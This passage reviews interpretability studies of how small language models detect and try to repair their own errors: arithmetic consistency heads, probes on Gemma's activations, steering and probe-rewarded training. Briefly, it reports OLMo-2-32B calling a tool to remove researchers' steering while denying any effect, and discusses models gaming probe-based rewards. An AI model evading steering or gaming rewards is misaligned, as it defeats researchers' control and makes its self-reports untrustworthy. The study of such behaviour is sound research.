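The mathematics model scores almost perfectly on single errors but close to zero on repeated ones, and zero is what a model would score if it labelled every solution valid. All four models can do these sums, since they always continued with the right number when the researchers cut the text off after "5 + 8 =".

To find out what the models were doing instead, the researchers used a fast approximation of activation patching. Between 100 and 900 connections, fewer than 0.1% of the total, were enough to reproduce almost all of the difference between the scores for "valid" and "invalid". Most of these connections are in the middle layers, at the token where the solution states its final answer. They include a few attention heads that the researchers call consistency heads.

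Qwen splits the number 13 into two tokens, "1" and "3". One of its consistency heads, in layer 12, attends from each digit of the final answer to the corresponding digit of the sum when the two are the same. For the apple problem, it would respond as follows:

| Written solution | First digits | Second digits | What the head signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples. | match | match | agreement |
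| 5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples. | match | differ | disagreement |
| 5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples. | match | differ | disagreement |
| 5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples. | match | match | agreement |

If $r$ is the written sum and $a$ the final answer, a sound solution has to satisfy

$$r = 5 + 8 \quad\text{and}\quad a = r$$

The head tests only the second condition. The last solution in the table breaks the first condition but satisfies the second, so the head does not distinguish it from the correct solution.

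Attention patterns alone don't prove that a head affects the verdict, so the researchers ran each model on solutions with a repeated error and replaced the patterns of two to six consistency heads with patterns from solutions where only the sum was wrong. All four models then caught significantly more of the repeated errors. But the researchers had multiplied the replacement patterns by more than 3, so the experiment shows that these heads can change the verdict when they respond unusually strongly.

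### Why the right sum arrives too late

A model can work out that 5 + 8 is 13 and still accept 16 because it checks the answer before it computes the sum. The researchers found most of the connections that compute the sum in the upper layers. They also trained probes to read the correct sum from each layer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probes succeeded only in the upper layers, well above layer 12, where the consistency head checks the answer.

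A head in layer 12 can use only what the layers below it have computed, even when it attends to earlier tokens, because it reads those tokens' activations at layer 12. If layer 22 computes the sum as 13, heads above layer 22 can read that result at later tokens, but the head in layer 12 can't. It can compare the two numbers written in the text with each other, but it can't check them against an independently computed sum.

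The researchers then supplied the missing connection. In Qwen, they took the activation from layer 22 at the first digit of the written sum and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. At the "1" of "16", the model is predicting the next digit, so its upper layers presumably contain the correct one, a 3. Adding that activation at the "6" gives the lower layers something to compare the written digit with. They report that this improved the detection of repeated errors by around 81%, apparently in percentage points, from 12.4%. The model's accuracy on errors in the sum alone didn't drop much, so the added activation doesn't seem to have overwritten anything important.

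The same method worked well in the mathematics model and in Phi-3-Mini. Llama improved more modestly, which the researchers attribute to the simplicity of the method. A standard transformer has no such path from upper layers to lower ones. But if a model wrote out its calculation before judging the solution, the "13" would be available to every layer.

Phi-3-Mini fits the timing explanation: probes could read the sum to some extent in its middle layers, and it was the best at catching repeated errors. The Qwen mathematics model fits less well, because the researchers also report moderate probe accuracy in its middle layers, yet it was the worst at catching these errors. Having the sum available earlier may therefore not help unless the heads that judge the solution use it.

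The study looks at how four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters check sums of two single-digit numbers. It doesn't show that much larger models do this the same way. The researchers also planted the errors by changing one digit in a correct sum, and a model's own arithmetic mistakes might look different.

### A judgement stored at the end of the line

Consistency heads compare pieces of text without using what the model knows, but a group at Google DeepMind has found a signal that does seem to use that knowledge. Their work started with verbal confidence, the rating a model gives when asked how sure it is. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found that the model already has the information for this rating when it gets the request. Attention gathers the information from the answer's tokens and stores it at the first token after them, and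 the model retrieves it from there when it states its confidence.

That token is often just a newline. The researchers also found that its activations explain much of the variation in stated confidence that the answer's token probabilities don't. This suggests that the model's stated confidence reflects more than how probable the answer's wording was.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, then tested whether the same signal helps a model recognize its mistakes. They borrowed a distinction from research on human and animal decisions. In a first-order system, one signal both selects the answer and determines the confidence. For a language model that always picks the most probable answer $a$ to a question $q$, this means

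$$a^* = \arg\max_a\ p(a \mid q) \qquad\qquad \text{confidence} = p(a^* \mid q)$$

A first-order system chooses the answer in which it has the highest confidence, $a^*$, so it can't rate any other answer higher. A second-order system evaluates the finished answer with a signal that is partly independent of the one that selected it, so it can rate an alternative above $a^*$. Kumaran and colleagues compare the two systems to recall and recognition. People who can't recall a name may come up with the wrong one and still recognize that it is wrong.

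A first-order system could infer that its answer is probably wrong if, for example, its best answer has a probability of only 20%. The claim that such a system has no basis for detecting its errors is therefore a little too strong. But the system couldn't conclude that another answer is better, so it would have no reason to change its answer.

The experiment had three steps:

1. *Answer.* Gemma 3 27B answered a question without giving any reasoning, then chose one of ten levels of confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
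2. *Verify.* In a new prompt, it saw the question and its answer and had to write Y or N to indicate whether the answer was correct.
3. *Answer again.* It saw the question, its first answer and its verdict, and gave what it now believed to be the correct answer.

The main test used 7,227 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. The model always picked its most probable next token, so a better second answer couldn't result from random sampling. During the second step, the researchers recorded the activations at the newline after the answer. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so these activations can depend on the question and the answer but not on the later instruction to verify.

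### Gemma endorses most of its wrong answers

Gemma got 75.5% of the questions right on its first attempt and 79.2% on its second. It endorsed 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had endorsed. In both cases, only about a third of the changed answers became right.

The improvement is notable because many studies have found that models do worse when they revise without outside feedback. But the self-check may not account for all of the improvement. The first prompt banned reasoning but the last one didn't, and Kumaran and colleagues note that the second answers often contained reasoning. They also needed a language model to grade these longer answers. Its grades agreed with simple text matching on 93.2% of first answers but only 83.8% of second answers.

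A second task, MNLI, avoids both problems. The model decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and in this experiment it had to reply with a single label both times. Its accuracy still rose, from 71.6% to 73.9%. Qwen 2.5 7B also improved on TriviaQA, from 58.5% to 63.2%, and it endorsed 50.4% of its wrong answers.

To find out why Gemma accepts so many errors, the researchers took 1,929 of the questions and gave it three wrong answers to each, written by GPT-4o. Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of those that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 2% of those unrelated to the question. It accepted 59% of its own errors on the same questions.

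This could mean that Gemma prefers its own work, or that it knew less about the questions it got wrong itself. Gemma already knew the answer to most of the questions GPT-4o got wrong. After rejecting one of GPT-4o's wrong answers, it gave the right one 83 to 89% of the time. Its own errors occur on questions where its recall failed, so a check that relies on the same knowledge would be less likely to catch them. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

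### What does the stored signal predict?

Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on the newline activations and compared them with what an observer could measure from the model's outputs. Among the wrong answers, where Gemma's verdict matters most, the probabilities of the answer's tokens barely predict whether Gemma will reject the answer, with an AUROC of 0.53. Gemma's stated confidence reaches 0.70, and the two combined reach 0.715. A probe on layer 30 reaches 0.958. The wording alone can't account for this, since a classifier that used only the words and lengths of the questions and answers reached 0.564 when predicting the verdict across all answers.

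The 0.958 measures how well the probe predicts which errors Gemma will reject and which it will endorse. Every answer in this group is wrong, so the figure can't show how well the probe separates right answers from wrong ones, and it doesn't mean that Gemma knows when it is wrong 96% of the time. Across all the questions, the probe's score has a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of Gemma's verdict and only 0.46 with whether the answer was correct. So the verdict, even when it endorses an error, is largely settled by the time Gemma reaches the newline, before the instruction to verify.

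Stated confidence is no better than the token probabilities at predicting whether the first answer is correct (AUROC 0.74 against 0.76). But stated confidence and the newline activations track whether the model later judges its wrong answers to be wrong, and the token probabilities don't. This is good evidence for a second-order signal, an evaluation partly separate from the token probabilities, though not necessarily a more accurate one.

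The researchers also tested whether they could predict from Gemma's activations which of its 856 changed wrong answers would become correct. Measurements from its outputs did no better than chance, with a combined AUROC of 0.475, while the probe reached 0.614. Given one error that Gemma fixed and one that it replaced with another error, the probe would rank the pair correctly about 61% of the time. The activations may contain some information about whether the model has the knowledge to do better, but the signal is far too weak to rely on for any single answer.

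Other tests gave higher figures. The equivalent probe reached 0.679 in Qwen, and 0.862 on MNLI for statements that Gemma had wrongly labelled neutral, where rejecting the label leaves only two alternatives. For the wrong answers written by GPT-4o, it reached 0.81 to 0.86, although Gemma could answer most of those questions. To check whether the probe was simply detecting easy questions, Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma answer each question 20 times and used its success rate to measure how reliably it could recall the fact. The probe still improved their predictions after they accounted for this.

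The experiments found no single "fixable" direction that works for both TriviaQA and MNLI. A probe trained to predict successful corrections on TriviaQA scored 0.547 on MNLI, and one trained on MNLI scored 0.477 on TriviaQA. Probes for the verdict transferred better, but mainly from MNLI to TriviaQA. The MNLI probe scored 0.934 on TriviaQA, while the TriviaQA probe scored only 0.587 on MNLI.

### Is the signal needed?

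To find out whether Gemma uses this signal, the researchers also intervened on the activations. They measured the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with a statistic called $d'$:

$$d' = z(\text{share of right answers endorsed}) - z(\text{share of wrong answers endorsed})$$

Here $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A value of zero means the model endorses right and wrong answers equally often.

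On 1,000 questions, Gemma's $d'$ was 1.17. The researchers then replaced the input for the answer's tokens with an average taken over other trials, so that the model could no longer see which answer it was judging. This reduced $d'$ to 0.09. Next they restored the original activation at one token and one layer at a time. Restoring the newline at layer 30 brought $d'$ back to 0.89, which is a recovery of

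$$\frac{0.89 - 0.09}{1.17 - 0.09} \approx 74\%$$

Restoring activations at the last token of the answer at layer 15, or at the last token of the prompt at layer 35, gave full recovery. This order suggests that the model begins to evaluate the answer at the answer's own tokens, consolidates the result at the newline and uses it at the end of the prompt to write Y or N. A probe could also predict the verdict from the token right after the newline, but that token contributed nothing at any layer, so a researcher using only probes might have mistaken it for part of the mechanism.

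In the opposite experiment, the researchers left the answer intact and replaced only the newline's activation with an average. This had almost no effect at any layer, changing $d'$ by at most 0.06. Doing the same to the last token of the answer in the early and middle layers destroyed the model's ability to detect errors, with $d'$ falling to −0.21 at layer 22.

Replacing the newline's activation mattered only when the answer token's activation was replaced too. At layer 27, $d'$ was 0.82 after replacing the answer token's activation alone and 0.31 after replacing both. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the two tokens carry the same evaluation, so the model can manage without the copy at the newline. Qwen showed the same pattern. This redundancy makes it harder to control error detection by editing the newline signal alone, but researchers can still read that signal.

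The recovery experiment also leaves some doubt about what the newline contains. Attention could have copied the answer itself to the newline along with a judgement of it. Restoring the newline would then give later layers access to the answer again, and they could evaluate it themselves. The probe results make it likely that the newline also contains a judgement, but they don't show that the judgement restored the model's performance.

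The signal also does not meet Lindsey's definition of introspection. In the verification step, Gemma is given its answer in a new prompt, without the activations that produced it, and the same probe works on answers that GPT-4o wrote. The signal is therefore an evaluation of text, which another model with the same knowledge could make in the same way. It may indicate that an answer is doubtful without indicating how the model arrived at it.

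### Familiarity, agreement and fit

These mechanisms respond differently to the paper wrongly attributed to Karpathy. The known-answer circuit allowed the reply because his name was familiar. A consistency check like the one found in the arithmetic models would also miss the mistake, as long as the reply used the same title throughout. A judgement of fit is more likely to catch it, because it can use the model's stored information about the paper and its real authors. But a famous deep learning paper fits a deep learning researcher quite well, and Gemma most often rates wrong answers as correct when they are plausible.

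The causes of failure also differ. The arithmetic models have the knowledge they need, but it reaches the upper layers too late for the check. On trivia, the check comes after the answer and can use more of the model's knowledge, but that knowledge is often the source of the error. In the Karpathy example, the check comes before there is an answer, so it can assess only the question.

The evidence comes from different models doing different tasks, and it doesn't show that any one model uses all of these checks. Even a model that did could miss many errors, because a wrong fact about a well-known person might pass every check if it were stated consistently and plausibly. The answers studied are all short, usually a name, a label or a two-digit number, so we can infer little from them about what probes might find in long chains of reasoning, where a mistake can occur hundreds of tokens before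 the answer.

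## Can an internal error signal be used to repair the answer?

If a model's activations show that its answer is probably wrong, a developer could try to use that signal to get a better answer. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) tried four ways of doing this in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* and concluded that the signal can be used to detect errors but not to fix them.

One study trained a linear probe on 100 solutions that models wrote to problems from MATH-500, a set of mathematics questions. The probe reads the activation at the last token of a solution and predicts whether the final answer is wrong. On 200 other problems, it reached an AUROC of 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 0.67 for the model's own confidence ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, those ratings averaged 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones. In one example, the model was asked how much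 milk a farmer collects in a week but multiplied the daily amount by 30. It rated its confidence at 5, while the probe gave the solution an error score of 0.93.

The signal also appears early. A probe reached 0.79 after the first reasoning step, while a classifier that used only the words of that step reached 0.59. Yuan and colleagues take the difference as evidence that the model conceals what it knows. But their classifier only weighs which words occur, so it can't check a calculation as a careful reader would.

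The 0.95 figure is also the best held-out result. The probe reached 0.72 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.74 on Qwen2.5-7B, 0.81 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.85 on a small DeepSeek reasoning model. Even for Qwen2.5-3B, a separate analysis of 89 solutions gave 0.80 for the full solution.

A probe could score well just by recognizing hard problems. To check for this, the researchers sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. In the 3B model, wrong solutions had an average error score of 0.48 and right ones 0.28. In the 14B model, the averages were much closer, at 0.50 and 0.45. Only 13 to 24 problems per model could be used in these comparisons, because the solutions to the others were all right or all wrong.

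### Four attempts at a repair

The repairs used the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5. This table gives the share of correct answers before and after each repair. For the choice among 12 solutions, "before" is the share correct when a solution is picked at random.

| Repair | 3B before | 3B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, best of five strengths | 53% | 56% | 60% | 64% |
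| Choosing among 12 solutions by probe score | 56% | 62% | 72% | 70% |
| Asking for a revision of every answer | 60% | 57% | 70% | 67% |
| Asking for a revision of wrong answers only | 60% | 61% | 70% | 71% |
| Replacing activations with those from a correct solution | 65% | 35% | 33% | 33% |
| Blending the two sets of activations equally | 65% | 0% | 33% | 7% |
| Subtracting the error direction on the patching problems | 65% | 65% | 33% | 47% |

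For steering, the researchers changed the activation $h$ along the probe's direction $\hat w$, scaled to length 1:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$$

The gains are small, and even with 200 problems, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The formula multiplies the activation's component along $\hat w$ by $1-\alpha$, so any strength above 1 reverses its sign. At a strength of 8, an activation that pointed away from "error" ends up pointing strongly towards it. The 3B model's drop to 47% at that strength therefore shows little about what a consistent push away from error would do.

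Choosing among samples should be easier, because the right answer is often already there. At least one of the 12 solutions was correct for 88% of problems in the 3B model and 91% in the 7B model. But the probe did worse than a majority vote, which reached 75% in both. The difference between comparing problems and comparing solutions could explain this. Suppose the probe's score for solution $j$ to problem $i$ has two parts:

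$$s_{ij} = d_i + t_{ij}$$

Here $d_i$ reflects how hard the problem is and $t_{ij}$ reflects the quality of that solution. Both help separate right from wrong answers across many problems, so both raise the AUROC. But $d_i$ is the same for all 12 solutions to a problem, so only $t_{ij}$ helps choose among them. Cao and colleagues similarly found that self-ratings hardly varied among attempts at the same question.

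The researchers asked the model to review its solution and correct any errors. Using the probe to choose which solutions to retry didn't change accuracy. Even a perfect trigger, which used the known answers to retry only wrong solutions, added just one point. Since the 3B model got 40% of problems wrong, it must have repaired about one wrong answer in 40. Retrying every solution lowered accuracy by three points, so the same prompt must have spoiled about one correct answer in 15. At those rates, about 73% of the answers selected for a retry would have to be wrong to keep accuracy from falling.

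However, the perfect trigger only controlled when the prompt was sent. The prompt was an instruction to correct errors "if" the model found any, so it did not state that the answer was wrong.

### Is the signal only diagnostic?

Yuan and colleagues call the signal "diagnostic, not causal" and compare it with a thermometer, which can measure a fever but can't cure it. Their results suggest that these repairs don't work well in two small models. But choosing among samples or asking for a retry doesn't change the signal, so neither method can show whether the signal has any causal role.

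Patching changes its target, but it also changes other information in the activation. An activation taken from another solution carries that solution's numbers and its place in the argument, which may not fit the text the model has already written. In the 3B model, an equal blend of the original and replacement activations did more damage than a full replacement, so the drop to 0% probably happened because the later layers couldn't use the mixture.

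Subtracting only the error direction is a better test, and in it the 7B model's accuracy rose from 33% to 47%. All of the model's results in this experiment are consistent with a sample of 15 problems. If that was the sample size, the model went from 5 correct answers to 7, which is too little evidence to conclude either that subtracting the direction repairs answers or that it has no effect.

There is other evidence that a model can use a signal about its own success. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a model on a number puzzle and found that switching off as few as three attention heads could disable its self-verification. Those heads are therefore necessary for the check in that model. But disabling a mechanism is much easier than improving it, so the result doesn't show that a stronger signal would produce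 better answers.

Steering has also failed on medical questions. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), steering with one shared direction reduced accuracy by 12.1 points, and steering at three layers changed it by only 0.2 points. The interventions were strong enough to change 38 to 56% of the answers, but the changes didn't improve accuracy overall. A learned intervention that wasn't restricted to a straight direction raised accuracy by 2.8 points, which suggests that some of the failure comes from the steering method.

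### A puzzle with known dead ends

It is hard to tell where a solution to an ordinary mathematics problem went wrong. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty with ChainSearch, a version of the Countdown numbers game. The player combines some or all of six numbers to reach a target, using each at most once.

Suppose the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target is 425. Multiplying 6 by 75 gives 450, and no further moves lead from there to 425. Multiplying 10 by 50 gives 500, and subtracting 75 then gives 425. The model writes out each move and the remaining numbers, and it can write "BACK" to return to an earlier state.

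The researchers trained a model with four layers and only 3 million parameters from scratch, and it solved 71% of the puzzles. Its small size let them probe and steer it at many more places than would be practical in a large model. They labelled its activations in two ways:

- *Reachability* records whether the model can still reach the target from the current state without going back.
- *Final-answer correctness* records whether the expression at the end will be right.

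The two labels can differ, since a model may enter a dead end, go back and still solve the puzzle. Linear probes could decode both. For final-answer correctness, the AUROC was above chance early on and rose to about 0.94 by the end. The last part of that rise is less impressive because the model has by then written most of its search, leaving the probe little to predict.

Nwadike and colleagues then looked for a direction that would improve the search. They tried the probe's direction and the difference between average activations in right and wrong cases. They also tuned a vector directly to make correct final answers more likely. They added these vectors at different tokens and in different components, varying the strength and how often they intervened.

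None of the directions helped consistently. When the researchers steered attention heads on 256 test puzzles, the best settings corrected 5 wrong answers, but they also spoiled 4 right answers with the difference of averages and 3 with the tuned vector. Steering all 22 heads along the probe's direction fixed 3 answers and spoiled 7. If the model's usual accuracy held, about 74 of the puzzles were wrong before steering, so even the best settings fixed fewer than 7% of them. Intervening more often changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

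This is stronger evidence than the MATH-500 results, because the researchers could label every dead end exactly and built one of their vectors to raise the chance of a right answer. They tested 236 settings, but samples of 256 or 512 puzzles could still miss a gain of about a point, and a model of this size may not represent its progress the way a large model does. The experiments also cover only fixed vectors, added in the same way on every puzzle.

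### Why a verdict is not a correction

A fixed vector can't contain the solution to each puzzle. In the example above, the model needs to multiply 10 by 50, but another puzzle may need a different multiplication or a subtraction. The vector could help only by improving something common to all puzzles, such as how carefully the model searches.

The same limit applies to the error signal itself. Someone who learns that a solution is wrong can rule it out, but still has to find another. The six numbers in the example allow 30,965,760 combinations of order, brackets and operators, if one counts duplicates and illegal calculations. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, while picking out one of these combinations takes

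$$\log_2 30{,}965{,}760 \approx 25 \text{ bits}$$

Solving the puzzle takes fewer, because several combinations may reach the target and a trained model doesn't guess at random. But the model still needs the missing information, and if it could find that easily, it would often have answered correctly the first time.

A signal that contains the correct answer would be more useful than one that only indicates whether the model's answer is wrong. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, found such a signal in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, as it added three-digit numbers. One probe predicted the first digit the model was about to write, and another predicted the first digit of the correct sum. Both were over 90% accurate in the late layers, even though the model got about half of the sums wrong. It is less likely that the second probe was doing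 the addition itself, because a probe could read the two numbers to be added by layer 5, but the sum became readable only much later.

When a detector flagged a calculation in a word problem, though, Sun and colleagues told the model only that the step looked suspicious and had the model redo it. The detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. At best, the model corrected 21 of the wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 right steps unchanged. Telling it more firmly that it was wrong worked less well. The researchers didn't try giving the model the digit that their second probe had read, which would have directly tested whether a more specific signal produces more repairs.

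Another way to learn more than whether an answer is wrong is to find the faulty part of the computation. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLPs in Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders, then drew an attribution graph for each reasoning step. A classifier that used the structure of these graphs to detect faulty steps in arithmetic problems reached an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.54 for an ordinary linear probe. They also report correcting faulty reasoning by changing individual transcoder features. This is evidence that interpretability can help fix reasoning errors as well as find them, but they describe these interventions as exploratory, and their method takes too much computation for routine use.

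The weak result for linear probes contrasts with that of Yuan and colleagues, whose probe reached 0.81 on a Llama model of the same size when it judged whole solutions. Recognizing a solution that will probably fail may be much easier than recognizing the step that makes it fail. The two studies used different problems, so this is only a possible explanation.

### Stopping and abstaining

An estimate of whether an answer is correct is enough to decide when to stop a reasoning model. These models often keep checking an answer after getting it right, so stopping them there saves computing time. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split a model's reasoning at words such as "wait" and trained a probe to estimate whether each intermediate answer was correct. They then ended the reasoning at the first answer whose estimate exceeded a threshold.

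With the probe's threshold set at 0.9, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters used 19% fewer tokens on mathematics problems and kept its accuracy of 88.6%. A threshold of 0.85 saved 24% of tokens and reduced accuracy slightly, to 88.2%. Stopping by the probe was also more accurate than stopping after a fixed number of answers, at 87.4% compared with about 82.5% for a similar length.

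This benefit is compatible with the failed repairs because the probe saved effort but never raised accuracy above what the model achieved without it. The probe also has to suit the subject, since one trained on these mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.84 on them but only 0.63 on logic questions.

Nwadike and colleagues object that the model may have seen the mathematics problems in training, so the probe might partly detect memorized answers. They also point out that Zhang and colleagues read only the last layer, where the main computation is already over. Both objections weaken the claim that the model knows when it is right. The second matters less when the probe is used to decide when to stop reasoning, since a controller can still use a signal from the end of the computation to avoid starting another round.

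An internal error signal can also be used to make a model decline to answer. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) steered a model with a latent for unknown names, the kind Ferrando's team found, and the number of questions the model declined rose from 132 to 316 out of 400. The paper treats whether the model itself uses the latent as a separate question.

This kind of steering works mainly on errors the model is already uncertain about. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested it on versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 4,000 factual questions. Pushing the activations towards "unknown" made the three models abstain more often on uncertain errors, by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. On confident errors, the increases were only 5, 4 and 2 points. Steering would therefore give users little protection from confident errors, which are the most likely to mislead them.

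Steering at a constant strength also risks making a model decline questions it could answer. *Dr. No* (2026) describes a way to limit this in models that process images and text. For each input, the method averages the activity of a few features associated with abstention and uses this internal signal to set the steering strength.

### Training a model on its own signals

All of these methods leave the model's weights unchanged, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that training might succeed where their repairs failed. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B to deal with false claims in its own long answers. One pair of probes finds factual claims and flags those that are probably false. The system then asks the model to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim. A second pair estimates whether the retraction or correction succeeded, and these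 estimates determine the model's reward during training.

The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. The total has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Corrections in the text lead to fewer false claims later in the same answer | 35 |
| The model corrects or retracts the flagged claims themselves | 13 |

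So most of the improvement comes from preventing further errors. Training doesn't account for all of it, since the original model achieved a reduction of about 31% when it received the same warnings and its corrections went into the text.

At test time, the probes caught 56% of the trained model's false claims. The model replaced 22% of these with correct information and retracted 36%, while the other 42% remained unresolved. Overall, it therefore corrected about 12% of its false claims and retracted about 20%. Retraction was more common than correction, as one would expect if the signal indicates that a claim is doubtful but doesn't supply the right fact.

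Unlike the probe in the MATH-500 study, these probes were good at choosing among samples. With 256 candidate repairs per false claim, choosing by probe gave a success rate nearly 15 points higher than asking Gemma to grade the candidates in words. The probes were trained on examples of successful and failed repairs, which matched the choice they had to make. The labels came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, so outside knowledge influenced the signal even though the finished system runs without it. Gemini also graded the final results, so the evaluation could reflect some of Gemini's mistakes, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

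A model trained against a probe may learn to score well on it without becoming more accurate. Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on the activations of the original, unchanged model as it read each repair, so the model in training couldn't earn a reward just by altering its own activations. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026), which rewards models according to the strength of signals from attention heads, also keeps the part that computes the reward fixed during training. Neither precaution stops a model from learning to write inaccurate text that still earns a reward from the fixed probe. Prasad and colleagues found no sign of this after 360 training steps, but say longer training might change the result.

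## What happens when a model corrects itself mid-answer?

Sometimes a model stops partway through an answer, writes that it has made a mistake and starts again without prompting from a user or probe. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied this behaviour in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, and used a sparse autoencoder latent to steer the models towards an unrelated subject at every token.

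In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards the topic of body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying down. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, even though the steering continued. The second attempt contained a stray reference to Snell's law, a rule from optics.

Claude 4.5 Haiku graded the replies. It split a reply wherever the model explicitly started over, then scored each attempt from 0 to 100. The two attempts at the probability question scored 0 and 75. The researchers call a restart that improves the score endogenous steering resistance, and its rate is a product:

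$$\text{resistance rate} = \text{share of replies with a restart} \times \text{share of restarts that improve the score}$$

For Llama-3.3-70B this is 7.4% × 51%, or 3.8% of all replies. The four smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and three versions of Gemma 2, were all below 1%. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892 replies, so the steering must have caused the restarts. Steering with directions made from Wikipedia article titles gave a similar rate, 3.6%, so the effect doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders.

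Only one of the five models is large, and the study can't show whether its size, architecture or training explains why it differs from the others. The grader also counted a recovery only if the model explicitly restarted. The researchers tried a second grader that looked for silent recoveries, but a human rater gave the replies that this grader scored 8 or higher an average of only 3.3 out of 10.

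### Which latents contribute to a restart?

To find latents involved in restarts, McKenzie and colleagues shuffled the model's unsteered answers among the questions and searched for latents whose activity differed between matched and mismatched question-answer pairs. They found 26. Setting these to zero during steering cut the share of replies with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5% and the resistance rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Zeroing random latents with similar activity caused no drop.

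In a summary on their company's website, McKenzie and colleagues describe the 26 latents as firing during off-topic content, but in the paper they caution that roughly half don't fit that description. According to the paper's table, 14 are clearly more active when the text is off-topic, 4 show no clear difference, and 8 are on average more active when it is on-topic. Some have labels that suggest hesitation or noticing a mistake, while others seem to concern document formatting.

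The researchers also tested 20 new questions, to check that the latents weren't just suited to the original 38. Zeroing only the latents that favor on-topic text reduced restarts about as much as zeroing the others, which we wouldn't expect if the whole set simply detected straying. But each condition had only about 240 replies, and zeroing all 26 latents lowered the resistance rate only from 5.0% to 3.8% (from 12 replies to 9). The main experiment, with almost 4,900 replies per condition, is much better evidence that the latents contribute, although three quarters of the restarts remained even there.

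### Does the model notice the steering or read its own words?

The circuits that detect injected concepts respond to a change in the activations before the model has written anything about it. A model that restarts its answer could simply be responding to its own text, since by then it has written several sentences about the wrong subject.

To test whether off-topic text alone can trigger a restart, the researchers began new replies with the first 500 to 2,000 characters of derailed replies and let Llama-3.3-70B continue without steering. The model restarted in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering on, it restarted in only 2 to 3% of replies to the same questions, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. So off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, and steering seems to hinder the model more than it helps the model notice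 the problem. The comparison is rough because the researchers needed long derailed passages and so left out questions on which the model had restarted early.

Reading its own words explains less of what happens next. The steering continues after the restart, yet the model often stays on topic. Perhaps any recent on-topic text would keep it there. The researchers compared three kinds of text from 447 successful recoveries, all written under steering, and scored their relevance:

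| Text scored | Mean score |
|---|---|
| A reply with nothing before it | 8.7 |
| The continuation of an on-topic passage that the model had written without steering | 30.4 |
| What the model wrote after its own restart | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage provides a little under half of the improvement:

$$\frac{30.4 - 8.7}{54.5 - 8.7} \approx 47\%$$

McKenzie and colleagues leave open what causes the rest. Text that admits a mistake may be more helpful context than an ordinary passage, or the restart may engage other components, such as the 26 latents. The model might even use the steering as information about what to suppress. Selection could also explain some of the difference, because the researchers chose episodes in which the restart had worked but didn't choose the on-topic passages by how well they worked.

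A model can also act against steering without acknowledging it. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), OLMo-2-32B could call a tool that removed the researchers' steering. It called the tool on about 35% of turns under full-strength negative steering, compared with about 7% for random directions and 4 to 5% for positive steering. In one of those turns it also wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences, so its denial was a poor guide to whether the steering had affected it. But as with the restarts, the model may have been reacting to its own text.

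### More restarts without better ones

When one added sentence in the prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, the share of replies with a restart rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and the resistance rate rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of the restarts helped, with or without the added sentence. McKenzie and colleagues don't conclude that the sentence activated an existing monitor, since it may only have made phrases such as "wait" more likely.

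The researchers also finetuned Llama-3.1-8B on examples, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which an assistant drifts off topic, admits it and then answers properly. In one, a reply about adding fractions turns into a history of Roman aqueducts. They trained the model to produce only the part from the admission onwards, so that it wouldn't learn to drift. They varied the share of these examples in the training data from 10% to 90%. With a larger share, the model restarted more often under steering, but the proportion of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat.

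This suggests that a model can learn the wording of a correction without getting better at correcting itself. But the evidence comes from only one training recipe on one small model, and the training did not include steering. Training the model to recover while it is being steered might have produced a different result.

### Why did self-correction mostly fail in 2023?

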